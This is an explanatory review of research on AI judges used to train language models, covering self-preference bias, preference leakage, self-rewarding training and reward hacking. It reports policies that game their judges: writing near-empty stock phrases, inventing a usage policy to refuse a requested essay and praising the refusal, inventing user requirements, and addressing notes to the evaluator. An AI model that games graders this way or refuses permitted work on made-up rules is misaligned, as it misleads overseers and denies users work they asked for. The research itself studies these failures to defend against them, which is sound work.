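In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. The models tended to prefer their own summaries.

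The researchers had no human ratings of these summaries, but they argue that the totals reveal a bias. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 55% of the time, the two shares add up to 125%. They would add up to 100% if both models applied the same standard. The excess doesn't have to come from authorship, though, because a model that writes short summaries may rate short summaries higher whoever wrote them.

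GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with it. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own text because they recognize it, but acknowledge that a correlation can't prove this. In a more direct test, they labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. The other collection showed no clear effect. Judges used in training also don't normally see such labels.

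Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that judges like text they find predictable and their own text is predictable to them. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = e^−(average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 2 means the model gave each token a probability of about 1/2, and a perplexity of 4 means about 1/4. Lower perplexity therefore means the text is more familiar to the model.

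Wataoka and colleagues compared the choices of six open models with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the gap in perplexity was the same, most of the models chose similarly whether or not they had written one of the answers. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest apparent self-preference.

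A newer experiment suggests that familiarity explains much of the bias but not all of it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge answers from all four. Within its own family, each model judged a relative's answers, not its own. The judges gave text from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (perplexity 2.0), compared with −1.38 (perplexity 4.0) for text from other families.

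Awuni and colleagues had different judges assess the same answers, to separate favouritism from answer quality. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers more of the available support than the other three judges did, 49.7% against 42.1%, though 49.7% alone would look impartial. Across the four families, answers gained an average of 6.7 percentage points when the judge came from the same family. Accounting for how predictable each answer was to the judge cut the estimated effect by 61%. The researchers call this a description rather than proof of cause, since predictable answers may share other features that the judge favours.

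### Deserved preference and hard questions

If a model's answers are better than the alternatives, it should rate them higher when judging. Wataoka and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing GPT-4's judgments with human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52, was its bias score.

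Mistakes in the human votes could produce a score like that even if the judge were unbiased. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. Suppose its answer really is better in 90 of 100, people choose wrongly 10% of the time, and the judge is always right. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 82 comparisons, and the judge agrees with 81 of those votes. They prefer the other answer in 18, but nine of those votes are mistakes, so the judge agrees with only nine of the 18. This judge would get a bias score of 0.49.

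Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the problem by using mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with checkable answers. They looked at questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model preferred that answer 86% of the time.

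The two figures are compatible because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct on 95 of 100 such questions, and it prefers all 95 of those answers and about four of the five wrong ones. Then 96% of its votes for itself are correct. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but favoured their own answers more often when they were wrong, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

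Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify another confusion. A model that fails a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. They therefore took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a better one, replaced it with another model's losing answer, and asked the judge to choose again. Only the extra support for its own answer counted as self-preference. The table shows some of their results, averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting final verdicts:

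| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
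| GPT-4, summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across all the experiments, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The GPT-4 result reverses part of the finding that started this research, although it rests on 59 summaries and on GPT-5's judgement of which were worse. The average also hides some large biases that remained. Many of the judges were small models with no excess self-preference, while Qwen2.5-72B kept a significant excess on all three kinds of checkable question. Its mathematics result comes from only 20 problems. Reasoning before the verdict had inconsistent effects under this control and often made the Qwen models more biased.

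The control can miss a preference for familiar text, which matters in training. If another model's wrong answer is also familiar to the judge, subtracting the judge's support for it removes the effect of any such preference along with the effect of difficulty. A judge could therefore pass this test and still reward a policy for writing predictably.

Self-preference also appears when judges check one criterion at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned programming tests into rubric criteria and asked 12 models whether programs would pass them. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. Such errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. A strong model's bugs are also harder to spot, which could explain some of the gap. But when Pombal and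 colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed, GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the model compared.

On HealthBench's medical rubrics, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, while the two Llama 4 judges graded their own answers more harshly than others'. In a separate comparison on instruction-following, judges favoured their own answers much more when comparing two answers than when checking criteria, perhaps because seeing both makes it easier for a judge to identify its own.

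Pombal and colleagues also tested both older explanations, low perplexity and self-recognition, on open models. Among the most familiar programs, judges were still 1.48 times as lenient with their own, so low perplexity doesn't fully explain the bias. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified a program as its own and 0.72 when it did not, which makes it plausible again that recognition plays a part. On the medical answers, however, the ratio was only 1.03 after matching for familiarity.

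After these controls, some capable models still favour their own writing, but the bias is much smaller and less widespread than early measurements suggested.

### When a bonus cancels out

All of these studies compare a judge's own answers with answers from other sources, but in GRPO the judge usually scores only the policy's answers. Suppose it scores two of them 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. If self-preference adds 0.2 to both scores, they become 0.8 and 0.6 but the advantages stay the same, so the judge overrates the policy's answers without changing what the policy learns.

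If a judge gives the same bonus to all of the policy's answers to a prompt, the bonus cancels in GRPO, even if its size differs from prompt to prompt, because GRPO compares answers only within a group. It also cancels when a reward model learns from comparisons between the policy's own answers, because only score differences matter there.

Pass-or-fail verdicts are an exception. If the judge accepts any score above 0.5, it accepts the first answer and rejects the second. Once 0.2 is added to both scores, it accepts both answers, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Uniform leniency can therefore slow learning, though it doesn't push the policy toward a particular style.

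A bonus that depends on familiarity can reverse the ranking. Suppose the better answer is written in an unusual way and scores 0.6, while the worse one reads like the judge's own prose. If the judge adds 0.3 only to the worse answer, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The advantages are again 0.71 in size, but now the worse answer has the positive one.

### How familiarity could narrow a policy

The ideal solution to the RLHF objective shows what repeated bonuses of this kind would do. Suppose the judge is a copy of the starting model and its reward is

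reward = quality + λ × ln p

Here p is the probability the starting model gives the answer, and λ is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), so among equally good answers the new probability is proportional to

p^(1 + λ/β)

When λ is positive, training makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and λ equals β. Training squares these probabilities and rescales them, which gives 66%, 24% and 11%. If developers then use the trained policy as both the next judge and the next starting model, the most common answer rises to 87% in the second round and 98% in the third. If they keep the original judge and starting model, it stays at 66%.

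*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes the limiting case in which the only reward is the policy's own log-probability. Training on this reward concentrates the policy on its most likely answer. This helps when that answer tends to be right, as it might on a familiar type of math problem, but for a poem or a piece of advice it mostly removes alternatives.

Policies become more predictable in training, but the judge isn't necessarily the cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Measured by a model from the other family, stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7–9% less surprising per token than those by their base model, and stories by the trained Zephyr models were 24–25% less surprising.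 Nearly all of this change came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

The models' preferences as judges barely changed. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the trained judges which story was better, and estimated that no judge's preference for the more predictable one had grown by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they couldn't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The result counts against a loop in which training makes a judge increasingly favour predictable writing. But a judge whose preference stays fixed, as λ does in the example above, could still cause narrowing.

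Training against a judge has reduced variety in at least one experiment. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) rewarded policies for solving math problems in different ways, as rated by a Qwen judge. A separate GPT judge, calibrated against people, found less variety in all three policies than in one trained for quality alone. During training, variety fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to the GPT judge. The Qwen judge evidently missed much of the decline, but this may be because it confused different wording with different methods, not because it favoured familiar text. To isolate self-preference, researchers would have to change only the judge's preference for familiar text and then measure the policy's variety.

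Experiments that reward a model's own certainty, without any judge, suggest how far the process could go. Certainty here means how strongly the model concentrates its predictions on a few possible next tokens. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), training was stable when certainty only set how much weight each answer received relative to others. When the researchers optimized certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then the model collapsed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on two small models in which certainty rose while accuracy on math problems fell to zero. A judge that also responds to quality should be less dangerous, since it can still score a better answer above a familiar one.

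### Preference data from several models

The cancellation argument fails when the candidates come from different models, as they do in some widely used preference datasets. A judge that favours its own model family then inflates the scores of only that family's answers, and the reward model can learn this bias as if it were a difference in quality.

Even a modest bias could have a noticeable effect. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge picks the one from its own family 56.7% of the time, which is 50% plus the average lift that Awuni and colleagues measured. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.27. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of that family's style by e^2.7, or about 15. A policy that used the style in 10% of its answers would come to use it in 62%. Real training would probably produce a much smaller shift, because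 the reward model would have to separate the style from everything else that differs between the answers.

The policy can also pick up the judge's style earlier, by imitating its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model judges a student trained on data that it or a related model wrote. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer 30,000 prompts each, fine-tuned separate student models on each set, and had the three original models compare the students.

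Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student, averaged over both judges. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Some models evidently have similar enough preferences that neither favours its own student over the other's.

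The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. When other recent models from the GPT and Gemini families did the judging, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 8.9%, and with older models from those families it fell to 2.8%. It also depended on what the student had learned from:

| What the related model supplied | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers for the student to imitate | 23.6% |
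| Preferences between pairs of answers, used for direct preference optimization | 5.2% |
| Four example answers in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

The second row most resembles RLAIF. It suggests that a student picks up a judge's tastes much less through preferences than through text, although the two kinds of training may also have changed the student by different amounts. Constitution-based training often uses both, since the policy first imitates revised answers and then learns from a judge's preferences.

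The judges did little better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. But a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote each answer 82.4% of the time. The students had therefore acquired recognisable habits, which the judges seem to have favoured without identifying their source. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers in a different style.

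Leakage affects evaluation as well as training. A developer who uses the same model to write examples, label preferences and grade the final policy will get a score that partly measures how closely the policy resembles that model.

### Models that judge themselves

Self-rewarding training uses the same model as writer and judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model answers prompts, scores its answers with a judging prompt, and learns from the resulting preferences through direct preference optimization. The improved model then repeats the process. Both its answers and its judgments improved from one round to the next. The researchers hoped this would allow continual improvement beyond what human preferences could support, but they expected the gains to level off in practice.

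Because the model compares only its own answers, a bonus it gives equally to all of them cancels out here too. The risk comes from the judge changing during training, as in the three-round example above. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found a related problem in self-refinement, where a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites an answer without any training. Over ten rounds, the models increasingly overestimated how much their answers had improved. GPT-4 and Gemini did so less than other models.

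Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a severe case in training. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned from its verdicts. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key to choose the preferred answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the inflation in acceptance disappeared. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning in writing. When it could reason, its accuracy was above 80% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points.

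Self-preference alone can't explain this failure, because the new errors also fooled models that hadn't written them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after one round |
|---|---|
| The policy's own starting model (Qwen3 4B) | 65% → 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% |

Much of what the policy learned was how to make wrong answers look right. Acceptance rose by 20 to 26 points among the Qwen judges and by 9 to 15 points among the others. Some of the increase may therefore be specific to the Qwen family, but Gemma's acceptance rate had less room to rise, and two outside models are too few to settle the matter.

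### Changing the judge's activations

If a judge represents self-preference internally in a simple way, developers might be able to subtract it. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided which summary was actually better. The researchers then looked for a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the judge's internal activations while it processes text. One method subtracted the average activations on biased verdicts from the average on unbiased ones. The other used gradient descent to find numbers that made the unbiased verdict more likely.

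Three of the four vectors corrected 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for itself, but they also overturned many correct verdicts. The table compares the two vectors made without telling the judge who wrote what with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself corrected | Deserved votes for itself overturned | Correct votes for the other model overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
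| Optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 49% | 11% | 8% |

With 100 cases of each kind, the optimized vector would correct 97 verdicts and make 97 others wrong. Fine-tuning would correct 49 and make 19 wrong, so it did better overall even though it corrected fewer biased votes. However, it had trained on examples of all three kinds. The averaged vector seems mostly to have made the judge vote against its own writing.

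Barzdukas and colleagues tested one small judge on one summarization dataset and did not train a policy with it. A vector that lowers the judge's scores for all its own writing equally would also do little in single-policy GRPO, where a uniform penalty cancels just as a uniform bonus does. To prevent narrowing, the vector would have to reduce the extra score the judge gives to the most familiar answers within a group.

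### Familiar styles and human raters

People favor familiar writing too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that annotators tend to prefer answers to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when other answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned human preferences perfectly could therefore still push a policy toward conventional answers. This part of the problem carries over from RLHF and doesn't depend on whether the judge wrote the answers.

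Human raters don't share weights with the policy, so updating the policy doesn't directly change their taste. A self-rewarding model's judgments change with every round of training, and the policy's writing habits may be familiar to an AI judge from the same model family from the start. RLHF differs less clearly from AI feedback in its reward model, which developers usually build from a language model, often one related to the policy. Human labels may limit the reward model's preference for familiar text but may not eliminate it.

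## Errors that only AI judges make

Some AI judges overrate their own writing, and some also accept responses that contain no answer. Accepting these responses is the clearest candidate for an error that only AI judges make, because even a tired person with the answer key is unlikely to mark such a response correct.

### Credit for near-empty answers

When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered that their AI judge was accepting responses that contained no solution (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, was given the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and only had to decide whether the response matched the answer. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had stopped solving problems and was writing stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution.

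A stock phrase can earn more reward in training than honest attempts, even if the judge often rejects it. Suppose the policy solves 40% of its problems and the judge recognizes every correct solution. Honest attempts then earn an average reward of 0.40, while a stock phrase that the judge accepts 67% of the time earns 0.67.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses to questions from five datasets. Some of the responses were blank or a single punctuation mark, and others announced a solution without giving one. The table shows how often selected judges marked them correct:

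| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned with added near-empty examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o's error rate on a response containing only a punctuation mark reaches 24% in the paper's detailed results. The paper puts the rate for punctuation at up to 35%, but that figure is for a blank response. Both rates are high for a judge that is given the correct answer.

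Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the flaw. On normal responses, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human judges almost equally well, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.88, but Qwen accepted near-empty responses more than four times as often as GPT-4o.

Larger judges weren't reliably safer either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions combined good accuracy with fairly low error rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. This may be because a capable judge solves the question itself, matches its own solution to the correct answer, and overlooks that the response contains nothing. Consistent with this explanation, the average error rate of Qwen2.5 72B on grade-school math fell from 87.6% to zero when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the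 answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five votes lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average error rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 13% to 40%.

### Closing the known holes

The last two rows of the table show how much training can improve a judge. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 160,000 existing examples of judged responses, plus 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labeled as wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject. Its judgments also matched human judgments as closely as GPT-4o's did.

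Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge, which cut the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1% before near-empty examples were added. The verdicts for that training came from Qwen2.5 72B, which itself tends to judge near-empty responses too favorably. A judge therefore doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's flaw if it learns only from verdicts on ordinary responses, where the teacher is mostly right.

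Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judge, but *Checking the Checkers* describes another team's experiment that included this step. With an unrepaired judge, 5 of 10 training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge on the near-empty responses it had wrongly accepted cut such errors during training from an average of 655 per run to 42, and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new responses that the repaired judges accepted 9–31% of the time, so a policy that explores further might still exploit these judges.

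Newer judges resist a related trick, in which an answer includes a note addressed to the evaluator. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, added such a note to the worse of two answers and counted how many correct verdicts changed. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, it reversed 77.3% for the small Qwen3.5 4B.

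Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, cheap judges that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of their correct verdicts. Mercury-Decide was the most vulnerable, although it was among the most accurate on ordinary comparisons. DReX-Max was about as accurate and never changed a correct verdict. A developer therefore has to test each model separately for this kind of robustness.

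These low rates suggest that accidental or clumsy manipulation rarely works. But the note was written in advance, whereas a policy in training makes thousands of attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed.

### Judges that reason, and what their policies learned

Letting an AI judge reason at length before it scores an answer is an obvious way to make it harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, following the design that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models, with a strong model standing in for human raters.

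The reference judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers to varied requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then trained reasoning and non-reasoning judges to imitate it, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning and score, and were then rewarded for matching its score.

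Next, the researchers used GRPO to train three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests. The judging prompt already included a warning about answers written to win a high score, because policies in preliminary runs had produced them.

The policies trained against the non-reasoning judges showed the classic overoptimization pattern. Nearly all eventually earned the maximum score from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

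In training under reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The curves alone would suggest that reasoning had solved the problem.

In one answer that Liu and colleagues read, the policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, refused a user's request for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, claiming that platform rules forbid writing essays. It made up a usage policy that banned exactly this request and added commentary approving its own refusal, much like the impersonation of the judge in the long mathematics run. The reference judge reasoned that the rules disallowed the essay, noted that there was no adversarial content, and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy consistently.

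The researchers rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times to target this behavior, but the judge still failed to detect it. No panel of human raters scored the refusals, but the researchers recognized the problem when they read them, and a person who wanted an essay would hardly be satisfied with a refusal.

Longer reasoning protected the judge against the exploits that worked on simpler judges. When Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, the resulting policies generally scored lower with the reference judge, and the judge with the shortest reasoning allowed the most hacking. But policies trained with the best-protected judges learned to fool the reference judge too.

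### The same answers under another judge

The deception also worked on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which differs from the training setup in its requests, prompt and judge. The benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse requests, won 89.6% of comparisons. This placed it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3, which won 92.4%.

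On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, the policy's win rate was only 39.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the hard prompts used a stronger baseline, o3-mini. The policy still had a higher win rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its answers probably misled the judge on these prompts too, though less often.

A policy trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers did even better, scoring 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to deceive in a different way, by describing extra requirements that the user had never stated and that its answers met. GPT-4.1 often treated these requirements as part of the request and marked the other answer down for ignoring them.

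Policies trained from Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B did not score as high on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting model made the difference. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so similar training might explain why the same answers fooled both. Using Gemini 2.5, which the benchmark also offers as a judge, would have been a more independent test.

### Why agreement was a poor guide

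Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the reference judge's on 738 new answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimization |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Overoptimization |
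| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | Overoptimization |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores from the reference judge |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores from the reference judge |

The judge that agreed most with the reference judge led to the classic overoptimization pattern. The third and fourth judges agreed with it almost equally well but led to opposite results. The test answers resembled the judges' training data, so they could not show how a judge would score the strange text a policy produces after a thousand training steps.

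Only the successful judges had been trained on the reference judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision makes a better judge, but it may also have copied the reference judge's weaknesses more faithfully. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses would also score well with the reference judge, while a policy trained against a less faithful copy would exploit errors that the reference judge doesn't share. The results fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require having people or an unrelated judge score all the policies.

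Either way, the reference measure failed, because its score was highest when the answers were useless. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues could tell that answers were getting worse because the reference score fell.

### Are judges open to appeals to policy?

Safety training may explain the invented rules, though Liu and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. Developers train chat models to follow usage policies and refuse requests that break them, and some methods, such as deliberative alignment, teach models to reason about those policies explicitly. A judge trained this way may have learned to treat citing a policy as a mark of a good refusal, without learning to check where the policy came from.

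The second deception, inventing user requirements, counts somewhat against the policy-training explanation because it has nothing to do with usage policies, yet it worked at least as well. Both deceptions put false information about the task inside the answer, and the judge treated it as if it had come from the user or the developer. The underlying weakness may be that judges don't track who wrote each part of the text, in which case policy training would explain only why one version was so effective.

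To tell these apart, researchers could write three versions of the same unjustified refusal, one citing an invented usage policy, one citing an invented request from the user and one giving no explanation. They could then compare a judge's scores for each version before and after the judge's safety training. If the hypothesis is right, that training should increase the credit for the invented policy much more than for the invented request.

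### Whether a second judge would notice

Adding judges from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the correct answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth this many independent votes:

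effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

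Choosing one model from each family didn't help, and having the judges reason first made their errors slightly more alike. On a test in which judges picked the better of two answers, the panel was worth 2.0 votes and did worse than its best member.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the sentence tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so people share mistakes too, though apparently fewer than AI judges do. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew labels at random from the pooled human votes instead of following individual people. This removes the effect of any habits a person carries from one item to the next.

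*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors well beyond one panel, in a study of 71 models answering four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. People would presumably exceed 33% too, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one of these models served as the judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it made the same mistake.

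AI judges from 2026 still tend to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked at cases where Jev, a decision model, was most confident in its verdict but disagreed with the human label. In these cases, three current language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors. Some of these may not be real errors. Most of the judges gave lower ratings than people did, and if the human raters followed unwritten conventions about the scale, every judge would miss those conventions in the same way.

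In their experiment on the capitals of former states, Yue and Vance replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges from different developers. The judges shared errors, so the vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers in that category. After training, the two policies refused to answer for 85% and 95% of the unseen capitals they had known.

These are mostly errors on ordinary answers, and two judges that share them aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same manipulation. On grade-school math, for example, GPT-4o accepted a blank response 35.9% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 14.8%. Requiring both to accept a response would let through about 5% of blanks if their errors were independent, and at most 14.8% if Claude accepted only blanks that GPT-4o also accepted. But *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on judges, describes manipulative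 text optimized against a small Llama model that also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4. Those judges are now old, but this finding and the Arena-Hard results make it unsafe to assume that a second AI judge will catch what the first one missed.

### Reward models accept nonsense too

RLHF reward models, though trained on labels from people, can also give high scores to text no person would choose, such as the tornado sentence in the riddle from Gao and colleagues. Reward models that score individual reasoning steps have a similar weakness. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses.

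Giving credit for a blank response is therefore a new kind of error compared with those human raters make, but the reward models that RLHF optimizes against already make errors of this kind.

The difference matters most when developers try to correct the error. In RLHF, they can collect the policy's strange answers, show them to people and retrain the reward model on the new labels. People will reject a blank response or an invented ban on essays. If an AI judge supplies the labels instead, it will rate the strange answers as good, and retraining will reinforce the mistake. Human labels help less against answers that are wrong but persuasive, as Wen and colleagues found.

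## Teaching a model the specification it will be graded on

The original Constitutional AI method gave the model principles to use while revising its answers, but left them out of the examples it was then trained on. During reinforcement learning, only the judge received them, so the policy had to learn the standard from examples and rewards. Newer methods teach the policy the text of the standard. This should help when a policy fails because it hasn't learned what its developer wants, but it also teaches the policy the criteria its grader uses.

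### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) presents the best-known method of this kind, which OpenAI developed for its o-series reasoning models, such as o1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It then adds the relevant safety specification to the model's instructions and collects responses to requests that may call for caution. The model reasons in writing before it answers and cites the rules in its reasoning.

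The complete specification is too long to include every time. Rodriguez writes in *Inside Deliberative Alignment* that OpenAI sorts requests into categories, such as self-harm or extremism, and supplies the full rules for the relevant category with short summaries of the others. The rules cover which requests to fulfill, refuse or answer only with care, and how to word each kind of response.

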